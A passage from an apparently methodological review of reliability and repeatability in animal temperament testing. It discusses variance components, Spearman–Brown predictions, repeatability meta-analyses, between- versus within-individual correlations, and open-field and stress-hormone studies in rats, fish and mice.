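| Ten trials per animal | Individual-by-test part left | Residual part left | Reliability for the broad trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, ten times | .25 | .05 | .45 |
| Two tests, five times each | .125 | .05 | .59 |
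| Five tests, twice each | .05 | .05 | .71 |
| Ten tests, once each | .025 | .05 | .77 |

All four arrangements reduce the residual equally, because each has ten trials, but they differ in how much they reduce the individual-by-test part. Repeating one test doesn't reduce that part at all, so even after a thousand repeats the reliability could not exceed .50 (.25/.50).

An experimenter who uses only one test will not notice this limit. If they repeat the open-field test ten times, and then ten times more, the two averages will correlate at about .91 (.50/.55), but the reliability of either average as a measure of fearfulness across situations will still be only .45.

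Brennan shows the same effect with an invented study in which two raters mark each student's essays on three topics. The reliability is .74 if the investigator wants to know how well students write on topics in general, and .88 if the investigator cares only about those three topics. The data are the same, but a student's particular skill at one topic counts as error in the first case and as part of what is being measured in the second. An investigator who reports the .88 therefore can't use it to support conclusions about any other topic.

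The example also shows when the Spearman–Brown formula overestimates reliability. If the investigator doubles the number of topics from three to six, the formula gives a reliability of .85, because it assumes that the number of raters, and of anything else that causes error, doubles too. The correct figure is .82, because there are still only two raters, and extra essays don't average out a rater's consistent preference for certain students.

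The reliability lost by repeating one test instead of using different ones depends on the size of the individual-by-test component. If that component were .05 and the residual .70, ten repeats would reach a reliability of .68, but if they were .50 and .25, ten repeats would reach only .32. Ten different tests would reach .77 in both cases, because both components are divided by ten. Using different tests is therefore safer when the component's size is unknown. If the component is known to be small and a second apparatus is expensive, repeating the same test may be better.

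To estimate the components, a researcher has to give the same animals at least two tests, at least twice each. When all scores have the same variance, the correlation between two trials of the same test estimates the sum of the individual and individual-by-test components (.50 in the example). The correlation between trials of different tests estimates the individual component alone (.25), and the difference between the two correlations estimates the individual-by-test component.

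These figures concern an animal's rank among other animals. A shelter that fails every dog above a fixed score must also consider which exercises it uses, because one set may be more provoking than another and raise every dog's score. The dogs' ranking would stay the same, but more of them would fail. For such decisions, Brennan uses a separate coefficient that counts differences in difficulty as error. In the essay example, it is .68, compared with .74 for ranking.

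### Variance components in tests of practical skill

The components .25, .25 and .50 are invented, but researchers in education have estimated real ones. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed five data sets on practical skill. Three came from schoolchildren doing hands-on science and mathematics tasks. The other two came from US Navy machinists working in a ship's engine room and Marine Corps riflemen doing parts of their job, such as installing a field telephone.

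Trained raters hardly disagreed, though people had worried that they would when judging such complicated performances, and differences between raters contributed almost nothing to the error. The main source of error was the person-by-task component, which made up between 48 and 82 per cent of the total variance. Someone who did well on one task often did poorly on the next. A single task had a reliability of between .12 and .32, and reaching about .80 would take 8 tasks in the best case and 35 in the worst. Close agreement between the observers of an animal test may likewise remove only a minor source of error.

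Part of the person-by-task component may have been temporary. In most of the data each person did each task only once, so a bad day on one task looked the same as a lasting weakness at it. Shavelson and colleagues could separate the two for 26 pupils who did two science tasks in May and again in October. One task was to find out which paper towel absorbs the most water, and the other was to find out what surroundings sow bugs prefer. A lasting person-by-task component accounted for 32 per cent of the variance. Another 59 per cent was specific to the combination of task and occasion, as when a pupil did better on paper towels in May and on bugs in October. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 26 pupils and two tasks, but they suggest that an assessor should vary both the tasks and the days.

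Pupils' scores varied considerably even among six "mystery boxes", which were near-copies of one another and whose contents the pupils had to work out with batteries, bulbs and wires. This counts against the reply from some reformers that the tasks must have been too dissimilar. Shavelson and colleagues added that making tasks more alike would reduce the error but might make them less representative of the subject. Similarly, making a temperament battery more uniform could reduce it to five versions of the open-field test.

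These studies measured skill at practical tasks, not temperament, and a rat's fearfulness may carry over between situations either more or less easily than a pupil's knowledge of electricity. But the studies do show that researchers can miss a large component of this kind when they focus on checking the raters.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging reduces independent errors, meaning those where the error on one trial can't be predicted from the error on another. An error shared by all of an animal's trials stays in the average, like the teacher's dislike of one boy.

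A shared error doesn't change the animals' ranking if it shifts every score equally, but some errors affect certain animals more than others. Suppose one rat's cage stands next to a door that slams all night. The rat arrives at each trial tired and jumpy, and it scores as timid in the open field, the plus-maze and the light-dark box. Because these scores agree, the rat will seem timid by temperament. Adding more tests won't help, since the rat takes all of them after disturbed sleep.

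The remedy is to change the conditions between trials. If the experimenter moves the cages around every few days, each rat spends some nights by the door, so the door's effect on each rat varies from trial to trial and averaging can reduce it. Changing handlers between trials likewise lets averaging reduce the effect of rough handling.

Running all of an animal's tests on a single day creates a milder form of shared error, because each animal has good and bad days that affect all its tests. If this day effect makes up .10 of the residual in the earlier example with components of .25, .25 and .50, ten different tests still reach a reliability of .77 when spread over ten days. They reach only .60 when run on one morning, because averaging doesn't shrink the effect of a day they all share.

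The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the claim covers. *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams* notes that the Spearman–Brown formula is realistic when examiners draw questions at random from a large pool. Nobody has a pool of all the situations in which a rat might be fearful. Researchers choose tests they know and can set up easily. If these tests share a feature, such as an unfamiliar enclosure, a high reliability will apply only to situations with that feature.

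Sometimes there are no more measurements to average. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of ratings of a child's aggressiveness. It makes sense to ask how reliable ten trained student raters would be, because a researcher can always train more students, but the question is meaningless if the raters have to be the child's parents, because there are no more parents to ask. Similarly, an animal has only one first encounter with a given arena, so it makes no sense to ask how reliable an average of ten first encounters would be.

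*How many days are needed?* notes that reliability implicitly assumes unchanging conditions. Repeated trials can also break this assumption, because animals get used to a test. If all the animals calm down at the same rate, their ranking stays the same. If they calm down at different rates, the average mixes each animal's initial response with how quickly it gets used to the test. A rat that takes 60, 40 and then 20 seconds to leave its shelter has the same average as one that takes 40 seconds every time, although the first rat started slower and the second never sped up.

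If the first trial correlates well with the second but poorly with the tenth, the animals' ranking is drifting and the Spearman–Brown formula no longer applies. A researcher may then do better to score the first response and the rate of change separately.

### A reliable score for the wrong trait

Even when all these assumptions hold, high reliability does not show that a battery measures a single trait. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that as tests assembled at random from a pool of items get longer, their reliability approaches 1, however many traits the items reflect.

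A battery can be reliable even when its total mixes two traits. Suppose half the tests in a large pool of rodent tests reflect fearfulness and half reflect general inactivity, and the two traits are unrelated. Tests of the same trait correlate at .40 and tests of different traits at zero, so the average correlation is about .20. A battery of twenty tests drawn at random from this pool has an expected reliability of .83. Yet even an endlessly long battery would correlate at only .71 with fearfulness, and equally well with inactivity. A high total therefore would not distinguish a fearful rat from an inactive one.

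The tests here fall into two groups, a problem readers could see in the separate correlations but not in the average. If researchers publish only a single reliability figure, readers can't check for this.

Changing the method of measurement can reveal a different kind of error. Shavelson and colleagues compared four ways of assessing the same science tasks: watching the pupils work, reading their notebooks, having them do the task on a computer, and asking short written questions. Notebooks agreed well with direct observation, with correlations of .84 and .71 on the two tasks, but the average correlation between any two of the four methods was only .42. Some of the disagreement must be ordinary error, since each score covered just two tasks. But the researchers concluded that the methods may measure different aspects of achievement, which repeating any one method could not have revealed.

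### Low reliability among similar animals

Reliability also depends on how much the animals differ. Two rat colonies might both average 50 seconds of centre time, with an error variance of 100. In one colony the variance between individuals is also 100, so one trial has a reliability of .50. The other colony consists of close relatives and has a variance between individuals of only 25, so one trial has a reliability of .20. The rats in the second colony are as consistent from day to day as those in the first, but they are harder to tell apart. An experimenter needs sixteen trials of each rat, instead of four, to rank them with a reliability of .80.

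Equal reliabilities can also mislead. *The mean matters* (Dochtermann and Royauté, 2019) illustrates this with simulated data on two populations of unicorns. Both have the same average aggression and a repeatability of .80, but individuals differ much more in one population than in the other. Error is also larger in that population, by the same proportion, so repeatability doesn't reflect the difference. The paper suggests also reporting the variance between individuals divided by the square of the mean, times 100. For the two rat colonies this gives 4 and 1, which shows that the first colony is more varied. The measure requires a scale with a true zero, such as seconds or distance, and doesn't work for scores already rescaled to an average of zero.

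Among the pupils who did the paper-towel and sow-bug tasks, a single task scored once by one rater had a reliability of only .04. Shavelson and colleagues attribute this partly to large errors and partly to nearly all the pupils scoring well, which left little difference between them to detect.

The same problem can arise when researchers compare groups, such as breeds of dog. Averaging over many dogs reduces the error in a breed's score, but breed averages can still be less reliable than individual scores, because breeds may differ less from one another than individual dogs do. Brennan (1993), in *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores*, found this pattern in a mathematics test given in the schools of one American state. Scores varied much less between schools than between students, and reliability was .86 for school averages compared with .92 for individual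 students, even though schools had about 145 students on average.

Dochtermann and Royauté therefore ask researchers to publish the variance components and the mean along with the repeatability. With those figures, a reader can tell whether a low repeatability came from noisy trials or from similar animals. If the study also included more than one test, the reader can work out how much a different combination of tests and repeats would have improved reliability.

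## How far one trial agrees with a repeat and with a different test

Biologists have tested the same animals more than once in well over a hundred studies, so we have a fair idea of how well one trial agrees with a repeat. They have less often checked whether an animal that looks bold in one test also looks bold in a different one.

### Agreement with a repeat

Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, collected 759 published estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species, from fruit flies to elephant seals. The average was .37, which means that a little over a third of the variation in scores came from differences between individuals. The rest came from changes in each animal's behaviour and from errors in measuring it.

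Suppose an experimenter tests 100 fish once and labels the boldest 25 "bold". If scores follow a bell curve and repeatability is .37, only about 10 of those 25 will be among the boldest 25 on a second trial, compared with about 6 by chance. If we pick two of the 100 fish at random, the one that was bolder in the first trial has about a 62 per cent chance of being bolder in the second, compared with 50 per cent if the trials were unrelated.

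Only a minority of the estimates behind the average come from temperament tests. Nearly two-thirds concern courtship or mate choice, including features of male frogs' calls. Only 7 concern exploration, 24 activity, 34 responses to predators and 46 aggression. Mammals supplied only 25 of the 759 estimates, and Bell and colleagues left out studies of domesticated animals, so applying the average to a shelter dog or a laboratory rat is an extrapolation.

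Other evidence suggests that .37 is still about right. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* cites a second meta-analysis with a somewhat higher average, .48. Several individual studies have found lower values:

- For wild crickets tested in captivity, *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* gives .25 for shyness, .29 for exploration and .32 for activity.
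- In plateau pikas, small relatives of the rabbit, exploration, boldness and docility all had repeatabilities of about .33, according to *Parasites influence the physiology and personality in a small mammal (Ochotona curzoniae)*. With 90 tests of 30 animals, the figure for boldness could plausibly lie anywhere from .12 to .56.
- *Personality and metabolic scope in wild mice* reports .27 for docility. Many open-field measures came fairly close to Bell's average, but the time a mouse took to enter the centre was not significantly repeatable.
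- Observers of free-ranging male elephants found significant repeatability in only five of ten behaviours. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* gives .14 for aggression and .17 for dominance.

Even at .48, more than half of the variation in single scores would come from something other than lasting differences between animals.

### What raises or lowers repeatability

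In Bell and colleagues' data, mating, habitat selection and aggression were the most repeatable kinds of behaviour, and activity, mate preference and migration were the least. The repeatability of mate preference averaged .28 in warm-blooded vertebrates and .18 in cold-blooded ones. Bell and colleagues suggest that a female learns from the first test which males are available and adjusts her choice in the second. An animal that has already explored an arena once has also had a chance to learn about it before the second test.

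Bell and colleagues found higher repeatability when researchers retested animals within a year than when they waited longer, but only after removing two studies that had dominated the comparison. Those studies tested 972 and 1,318 individuals, while the rest averaged 39. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a one-year cutoff is crude, because some crickets live for only a few weeks. An experimenter can't use the comparison to estimate how much agreement to expect after a week rather than after six months.

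Bell and colleagues found that behavior was more repeatable in the field than in the laboratory in every subset of the data they examined. They had expected the reverse, because conditions vary more outdoors. One explanation they offer is that a varied environment lets individuals settle into different local conditions, which increases the differences between them. For example, a bird may tolerate people every time an observer visits partly because it nests beside a busy path. Some of the lasting difference between birds would then come from their surroundings.

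Repeatability did not rise with the number of times researchers measured each animal. This is expected, because repeatability describes a single trial, and extra trials only make the estimate of it more precise. Bell and colleagues advise researchers who want to estimate repeatability to test more animals on fewer occasions. Someone who wants to know about one particular animal needs more trials of that animal.

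Repeatability also describes a population, so a figure of .37 may come from a mixture of animals that do much the same thing every time and animals that change a great deal. Bell and colleagues think most studies contain such a mixture. Repeatability depends both on how consistent each animal is and on how much the animals differ from one another. Yet when Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä surveyed 430 researchers for *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, 69 per cent answered that it estimates how consistent or predictable individuals are. Only 27 of the 88 articles they reviewed published the variances needed to separate individual consistency from differences between animals.

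### When the second trial measures something else

Comparing only two trials can be misleading, because the result may depend on which two are compared. In *"Personality" in the Guppy*, Budaev (1997) let 29 male guppies approach a larger fish (a cichlid) behind glass on three consecutive days and recorded how long each guppy spent inspecting it. Scores on the first day were unrelated to scores on the second or third (*r* = −.01 for both), but scores on the second and third days correlated at .87.

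An experimenter with data from only the first two days would have concluded that predator inspection has no repeatability, but with data from only the last two would have called it one of the most stable behaviours known in fish. Budaev explains the difference by saying that the guppies were exploring an unknown animal on the first day and keeping watch on a familiar one afterwards. Averaging all three days would have mixed these two behaviours, so he used each fish's highest score instead.

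Most of the other behaviours Budaev measured were consistent from the first trial onwards. For example, the time a guppy spent frozen at the bottom correlated at .84 between two mirror tests two weeks apart. Sudden darting movements, which he called skittering, were not consistent in any of the tests, and he dropped them from the analysis.

### Correlating two traits measured once each

Biologists often want to know whether two traits go together, for instance whether bold fish are also aggressive. Many have measured each trait once per animal and correlated the scores. Petri Niemelä and Niels Dingemanse criticized this practice in *On the usage of single measurements in behavioural ecology research* (2018) because such a correlation mixes lasting differences between individuals with fluctuations within each individual.

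Suppose hunger makes a fish leave its shelter sooner and also makes it attack its neighbours. If a researcher tests both behaviours on one morning, the fish that happen to be hungry will look both bold and aggressive, and the well-fed ones will look neither. The scores will correlate even if bold fish are no more aggressive than others in the long run. The usual formula for attenuation leaves this out, because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Without that assumption, and with R₁ and R₂ as the repeatabilities of the two behaviours, the formula is

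observed correlation = between-individual correlation × √(R₁ × R₂) + within-individual correlation × √[(1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂)]

The observed correlation between two behaviours combines the between-individual correlation, which relates the animals' lasting levels of each behaviour, with the within-individual correlation, which relates their temporary departures from those levels. If both behaviours have a repeatability of .37, the between-individual correlation gets a weight of .37 and the within-individual correlation a weight of .63, so the observed correlation depends more on temporary states than on temperament.

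If two behaviours have no lasting correlation but a temporary (within-individual) correlation of .50, the observed correlation will be about .32. If boldness and aggressiveness have a lasting correlation of −.50 and a temporary one of +.50, the observed correlation will be +.13, and the researcher will report that bold fish tend to be more aggressive when they actually tend to be less aggressive.

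Biologists use "individual gambit" for the assumption that the observed correlation between two tests can stand in for the between-individual correlation. The name comes from the "phenotypic gambit", the older assumption that correlations between observed traits can stand in for genetic ones. The individual gambit is safest when the tests are far enough apart in time that an animal's state in one is only weakly related to its state in the other. The within-individual part of the correlation then shrinks towards zero, and the observed correlation has the right sign but is too small.

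Using the observed correlation between behaviors to estimate the between-individual correlation has often worked. Brommer and Class (2017), in *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, compiled 109 estimates from 30 studies of 22 species in which researchers had calculated both correlations. They expected the two to disagree, but on average the observed correlation was a reasonable guide to the sign and size of the between-individual correlation.

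If temporary fluctuations in the two behaviours had been unrelated, the observed correlations should have been well below the lasting ones. They were similar in size, which suggests that whatever makes an animal bolder for a day often affects its other behaviour in the same direction as lasting boldness does. Brommer and Class still warn that an average over many studies doesn't justify assuming this agreement in any particular one.

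### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Researchers can avoid the gambit by measuring both behaviours repeatedly in the same animals and fitting a multivariate mixed model to all the trials together. The model divides the variation in each behaviour into a part between individuals and a part within them, and estimates a separate correlation between the behaviours for each part.

Many researchers who took repeated measurements fitted a separate model to each behaviour and extracted the best estimate of each animal's level, called the best linear unbiased predictor (BLUP). They then correlated these estimates as if they were exact. Houslay and Wilson (2017) criticize this two-step method in *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology*. The second step ignores the large error in each estimate, so the result looks more certain than it is.

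In Houslay and Wilson's worked example, the shortcut gave a correlation with a *P* value of .0019. If the traits were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise in about two of every thousand studies. Analysing the same data in a single model gave a *P* value of .12, which is not strong enough evidence to conclude that the traits are related. Houslay and Wilson do not object to using the estimates to describe individual animals, such as to identify the boldest ones.

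Only one of the two variables has to come from repeated trials. A researcher can test a bird's boldness several times and relate it to the bird's lifetime number of offspring, which can be counted only once. The statistical models need a lot of data, and Houslay and Wilson take a model's failure to give a sensible answer as a sign that the study is too small for the question. If more trials are impossible, they accept the observed correlation as a fallback, provided the researcher states the assumption behind it.

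### When one trial per animal is enough

For estimating a group's average, however, one trial per animal is the most efficient design. Suppose a pharmacologist can run 60 trials on rats given a drug, and a single trial has a repeatability of .37. Testing 20 rats three times each estimates the group's average about as precisely as testing 34 rats once. Testing 60 rats once each is much more precise, because each added rat helps average out lasting differences between rats as well as chance variation from day to day.

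### Agreement between tests of boldness

Laboratories use different tests of boldness and compare their results as though the tests were interchangeable. White, Meekan and colleagues (2013) noted in *A Comparison of Measures of Boldness and Their Relationships to Survival* that researchers had seldom checked this assumption.

Beckmann and Biro (2013), in *On the validity of a single (boldness) assay in personality research*, examined the emergence test, which researchers have used on fish, birds, mammals, amphibians and invertebrates. They tested two species of damselfish, small reef fish, timing once how long each fish took to leave a holding container for an unfamiliar environment. They then observed the same fish repeatedly in their home tanks, measuring how active each one was and how long it took to come out of its shelter after a disturbance.

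Behaviour in the home tanks was highly repeatable, but the emergence score did not correlate with either home-tank measure on the first, second or third observation. It also did not correlate with the fish's average home-tank scores, which Beckmann and Biro adjusted for how quickly each fish settled down. They concluded that researchers should not use one emergence test to predict general boldness, and they questioned relying on any single test.

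Beckmann and Biro repeated the home-tank trials, so noise in those scores is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship between the two tests. But they ran the emergence test only once, and noise in that score could have hidden one. Suppose boldness in a strange place and boldness at home truly correlate at .60, the home-tank average has a reliability of .80, and the emergence test has a reliability of .37. The expected correlation between the scores is then about .33, and a researcher would need about 70 fish to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Beckmann and Biro would have had to repeat the emergence test too to rule out noise as the explanation.

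Two other objections are less damaging. Houslay and Wilson list Beckmann and Biro's study among those that used the two-step shortcut. But the shortcut makes it too easy to find a correlation, so it can't easily explain why Beckmann and Biro found none, although the true correlation may be further from zero than their analysis implied. Edwards and colleagues (2013) had objected to an earlier study in which Biro tested one of these species twice a day for a week. They argued that the surroundings grew more familiar as testing went on, so the trials did not all measure the same thing. In the later study, even the first home-tank observation did not correlate with emergence, so growing familiarity can't be the whole explanation for the missing correlation.

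Other comparisons have given mixed results. Carter and colleagues describe a study by Burns in which guppies took an open-field test, an emergence test and a novel-object test. The first two correlated with each other, but neither correlated with the third. In mountain chickadees, exploring a new object was unrelated to exploring a new room. The pumpkinseed sunfish that approached a threatening object most readily were not especially quick to try a new food.

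*Context Consistency and Seasonal Variation in Boldness of Male Two-Spotted Gobies* provides the clearest evidence for a general trait. In these small fish, an emergence test and an open-field test ranked individuals similarly. Both also correlated with how long a fish took to catch and how long it stayed still after a disturbance. These two measures differ more from the standard tests than the standard tests differ from each other, so it is less likely that the correlations merely reflect how fish react to strange tanks. Boldness may therefore be a broad trait in some species and a collection of separate habits in others, so a researcher can't assume that a test validated in gobies will work in damselfish.

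### Five stressors and the same rats

*Individual differences in the neuroendocrine response of male rats to emotional stressors* (Nadal, Gabriel-Salazar and colleagues, 2021) looked for a general tendency to react strongly to stress. The researchers exposed 32 male rats to five situations for 20 minutes each, over 15 days: a small, dim open field, a tiny platform a metre above the floor, a forced swim, a larger and brighter open field, and finally immobilization on a board. After each one, they took blood and measured three stress hormones: ACTH, corticosterone and prolactin. ACTH and corticosterone belong to the same system, since ACTH prompts the adrenal glands to release corticosterone, while prolactin belongs to a separate one.

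Average ACTH levels differed clearly between stressors. They were lowest after the small open field, higher after the large one and the platform, higher again after the swim, and highest after immobilization. Individual rats' ranks were much less consistent from one stressor to another. The table gives the correlations for three pairs of stressors with similar effects and two pairs with very different effects.

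| Pair of stressors | ACTH | Corticosterone | Prolactin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large open field | .65 | .32 | .52 |
| Large open field and platform | .64 | .65 | .53 |
| Swim and immobilization | .33 | .69 | .58 |
| Small open field and swim | .22 | −.02 | .13 |
| Small open field and immobilization | .25 | −.10 | .01 |

Rats that reacted strongly to one mild stressor tended to react strongly to another, but their reactions to mild stressors did little to predict their reactions to a severe one. Nadal and colleagues concluded that agreement between tests depended more on how similar the stressors were in intensity than in kind. For example, responses to the platform and the large open field agreed well, even though only the open field gave the rats somewhere to explore.

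Noise alone is unlikely to explain the weak agreement between the mildest and most severe stressors. Prolactin responses to the large open field correlated at .52 with responses to the small one and at .62 with responses to the swim. If a single trait lay behind all three, responses to the small open field and the swim should have correlated at .32 or more (.52 × .62), but they correlated at only .13. With 32 rats, a shortfall of that size could be chance, but the other two hormones also showed weak agreement between the mildest and most severe stressors, and two further experiments gave similar results.

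In the first of these, 37 rats went through the small open field and the swim two days apart. Their ACTH responses correlated at .16 and their corticosterone responses at .32, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second, 20 rats went through two severe stressors, confinement in a tube and then immobilization, 12 days apart. Their responses correlated at .64 for ACTH and .54 for corticosterone. A longer gap between tests therefore can't explain the lower agreement in the first comparison.

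Nadal and colleagues also checked whether earlier stressors had altered later responses. On average, rats that had been through three stressors reacted to the large open field no differently from rats new to testing. This is reassuring, but earlier experience could have changed how the rats ranked against each other without changing their average.

They concluded that researchers cannot identify rats that react strongly, or weakly, to stress in general. The ten correlations for ACTH average about .33, so by the Spearman–Brown formula, a total of the ACTH responses to all five stressors would have a reliability of about .71. But that total would combine the response to mild stress, which three of the five situations measured, with a largely separate response to severe stress. A rat with an average total might be calm in an open field and extremely reactive when immobilized, or the reverse.

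These results concern hormones, and behaviour may carry over between situations better or worse than hormone levels do. But they raise doubt about using the open field to study vulnerability to severe stress, because that test was among the mildest situations in the experiment.

### Guppies whose behaviour carried over

Budaev's guppies did show some agreement between different tests. He caught them in a warm stream from a Moscow sewage works, where guppies had lived wild for more than 20 years. Besides the predator test, each fish took an open-field test on three consecutive days. It also took the mirror test and a test of schooling with four other guppies behind glass, each twice, two weeks apart. He averaged the scores for most behaviours over the repeats before comparing tests, which removed much of the noise.

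Budaev first analysed the open-field and predator tests together and found two main dimensions, which he called Activity Exploration and Fear Avoidance. Activity Exploration ran from fish that moved about and inspected the predator to fish that froze. Fear Avoidance ran from fish that tried to escape to fish that froze. He then asked whether a guppy's position on these dimensions was related to its behaviour towards other guppies and its own reflection.

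Guppies that scored high on exploration also spent more time trying to reach the other guppies and looking at their reflection. Fish that tried to escape in the first two tests were more likely to push against the mirror, which Budaev thought might indicate aggression. The correlations were .66 and .84 respectively.

Those figures overstate the agreement. Budaev used canonical correlation, which searches for the combination of measures that gives the strongest relationship, and he had six social measures for only 28 fish. In a sample that small, six measures unrelated to a trait would typically reach a correlation of about .47 with it when combined this way. Both relationships were still significant in Budaev's statistical tests, which allowed for this search, though the weaker one was less secure.

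The predator and schooling tests also used the same tank, and Budaev scored freezing and movement in both. A guppy that froze in any unfamiliar tank would have looked unexploratory in one test and unsociable in another. The shared dimensions may therefore reflect either a broad temperament or a narrower unease about being moved to strange tanks. Observing the fish with companions in their home tanks would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

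### What a low correlation between tests can mean

If two tests of "boldness" barely correlate, the scores may be too noisy to show a real relationship, the tests may measure different traits, or they may involve one trait that shows only in some situations. For example, a rat's extreme reaction to stress may appear only when the stress is severe. Giving each test twice to the same animals distinguishes noise from the other two explanations. The table uses invented correlations between single trials.

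| Test A with its repeat | Test B with its repeat | Test A with test B | Correlation corrected for noise | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | .15 | .10 | .67 | Possibly one trait, but both tests are very noisy |
| .40 | .40 | .35 | .88 | Mostly one trait, measured with some noise |
| .70 | .70 | .10 | .14 | Two lasting tendencies with little in common |

The correlation between tests is .10 in both the first and third rows, so a researcher who gave each test once would see no difference between the two cases. More trials of each test might reveal a broad trait in the first case, but in the third row they would only confirm that the animals have two separate habits.

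To tell whether those habits are different traits or one trait that depends on the situation, a researcher has to vary the situation, because repeating the same tests can't show this. Making the milder test more threatening should bring its rankings closer to those of the harsher one if fear appears only above some level of threat, but should make little difference if the tests measure unrelated traits. Nadal and colleagues came close to this experiment by using five stressors, and their results fit a response that depends on the stressor's intensity.

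A control condition can help in a similar way. According to Carter and colleagues, Dingemanse and others tried to measure boldness in sticklebacks by testing them next to a compartment containing a predator. They then tested the fish next to an empty compartment and found no significant difference in behaviour, so they stopped calling the behaviour boldness and described it as a response to an altered environment.

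Two tests will also correlate weakly if one is so frightening, or so mild, that nearly all the animals react alike.

Two tests given on the same day can also agree because a passing state, such as hunger, affects how the animal behaves in both. If the tests agree well on the same day but poorly on different days, the agreement came mainly from such states.

These comparisons require more animals than many studies have used. A researcher who tests 30 animals and finds a correlation of .10 between two tests can't rule out a true correlation of .40.

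## What is gained by combining days, measures and different tests

A few experimenters have tested the same animals repeatedly and compared the averages with the single scores. Averaging over days raised reliability by about as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Adding further measures or different tests had less consistent effects, and sometimes one trial of a good test did better than a composite of several.

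### Averaging open-field scores over days

Researchers who use the open field have long counted how many squares of the floor a rat crosses (its ambulation) and how many droppings it leaves. If fear makes a rat both keep still and defecate, the two counts should be negatively correlated. In 1985 Klaus-Peter Ossenkopp and Dwight Mazmanian, psychologists at the University of Western Ontario, found that this correlation, usually thought to be weak, grew much stronger as more behaviour went into each score. It was −.17 for counts from single minutes, −.39 for whole sessions and −.59 for totals over four sessions.

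The attenuation formula predicts the change from −.39 to −.59 if one session measures each behaviour with a reliability of about .55 and the chance influences on the two behaviours are unrelated. On those assumptions, the correlation would approach about −.71 as more sessions were added.

Tachibana (1985), in *Higher reliability and closer relationship between open-field test measures on aggregation data*, put 80 young male rats in an open field for three minutes a day on four consecutive days. For ambulation, the four correlations between one of the first two days and one of the last two averaged .35. From that average, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of .52 between the average of days 1 and 2 and the average of days 3 and 4. Tachibana observed .51. The table gives the same comparison for all seven measures.

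| Measure | Average correlation between single days | Predicted for two-day averages | Observed for two-day averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulation | .35 | .52 | .51 |
| Rearing on the hind legs | .41 | .58 | .56 |
| Entries into the inner square | .41 | .58 | .61 |
| Time before first defecating | .33 | .49 | .50 |
| Number of droppings | .32 | .48 | .46 |
| Time before first urinating | .36 | .53 | .50 |
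| Amount of urine | .27 | .42 | .40 |

Every prediction was within about .03 of the observed figure. Two days of testing were still too few to describe an individual rat with confidence, because the best of the seven measures reached only .61.

The two studies found different correlations between ambulation and droppings. In Tachibana's rats, the correlation on single days lay between .01 and −.19, and averages over three days reached only about −.2. Correcting for the noise left in those averages gives about −.34, still only half the −.71 implied by Ossenkopp and Mazmanian's results, so too little averaging can't explain the gap. Tachibana's rats were only about five weeks old, and the animals' age or strain, or the arena itself, may affect how strongly the two behaviours are correlated.

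Tachibana did obtain a correlation of −.40, but only by also averaging the four brothers from each litter, which left 20 litters to compare instead of 80 rats. Because littermates resemble one another in how much they defecate, Tachibana argued that researchers should not count them as independent animals. That is a good reason to treat the 80 rats as less evidence than 80 unrelated rats, but a correlation between litters may not hold between individuals. Litters that walk more may defecate less because of something the brothers share, such as their mother's care, even if the more active of two brothers does not defecate less. With only 20 litters, the true correlation could also plausibly lie anywhere from −.72 to +.05.

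### When the first day differs from the rest

Tachibana's figures also suggest that the first day was unlike the others. Ambulation on day 1 correlated at .32 with the average of days 2 to 4, while ambulation on day 4 correlated at .64 with the average of days 1 to 3. If all four days had been equivalent, both correlations would have been about .50.

Ossenkopp, Sorenson and Mazmanian (1994), in *Factor analysis of open-field behavior in the rat*, looked for the reason. They gave 26 adult male rats four sessions of four minutes each, 48 hours apart, and derived 11 measures from each session. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many measures, and they used a form of it that keeps the sessions separate instead of averaging them first. They found two dimensions. "Emotional reactivity", marked by droppings and slowness to enter the inner part of the arena,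 was most prominent in the first session, and "exploration", marked by activity in the inner part, in the third and fourth.

Ossenkopp and colleagues discuss earlier work by Whimbey and Denenberg, in which rats that walked more left more droppings on the first day but fewer on later days. One possible explanation is that a frightened rat in a strange arena runs about looking for a way out. Averaging over all the days would partly cancel two real but opposite relationships. Ossenkopp and colleagues therefore object that aggregating over sessions discards information about how behavior changes from one session to the next. Tachibana acknowledged that an average can hide how an animal gets used to the arena, but still recommended routine aggregation because it improved reliability so much. A researcher can keep both kinds of information by reporting the first session separately and averaging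 the later ones.

Taking several measures in one session can't replace testing on several days. In Tachibana's rats, ambulation and rearing correlated at .67 on day 1, while ambulation on day 1 correlated at only .30 with ambulation on day 2. Rearing on day 1 therefore predicted how much a rat walked that day better than its walking on day 1 predicted its walking on day 2. Averaging ambulation and rearing from the same day would not remove any error they shared that day.

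The scoring method also links some measures. A rat that left no droppings received the maximum score for time before first defecating, so the two measures partly record the same fact. Their strong correlation, about −.7 on each of the four days, is therefore weak evidence that two separate behaviours reflect one trait.

### Lasting differences between genetically near-identical mice

Mice of the inbred strain C57BL/6J have almost the same genes, and laboratories raise them in almost the same conditions. *The third component, or intangible variation, is relatively consistent along time* (Vidal, 2015) tested whether any differences between such mice are noise that averaging would remove. The mice took an open-field test and a plus-maze test at about 8, 12, 17 and 22 weeks of age. The main group had 15 males and 13 females, and an earlier group had six of each.

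Correlations between single trials varied widely. Among males in the main group, for example, activity in the inner part of the open field correlated at .70 between the first and second trials but at .20 between the first and fourth. Vidal then averaged trials 1 and 3, averaged trials 2 and 4, and correlated the two averages. With both groups combined, the correlations for walking in the open field and in the enclosed arms of the maze were between .59 and .75. These mice therefore differed in lasting ways, although genes could hardly explain why. Averaging did not make every measure consistent, as the number of droppings left by females correlated at only .23 between the two averages.

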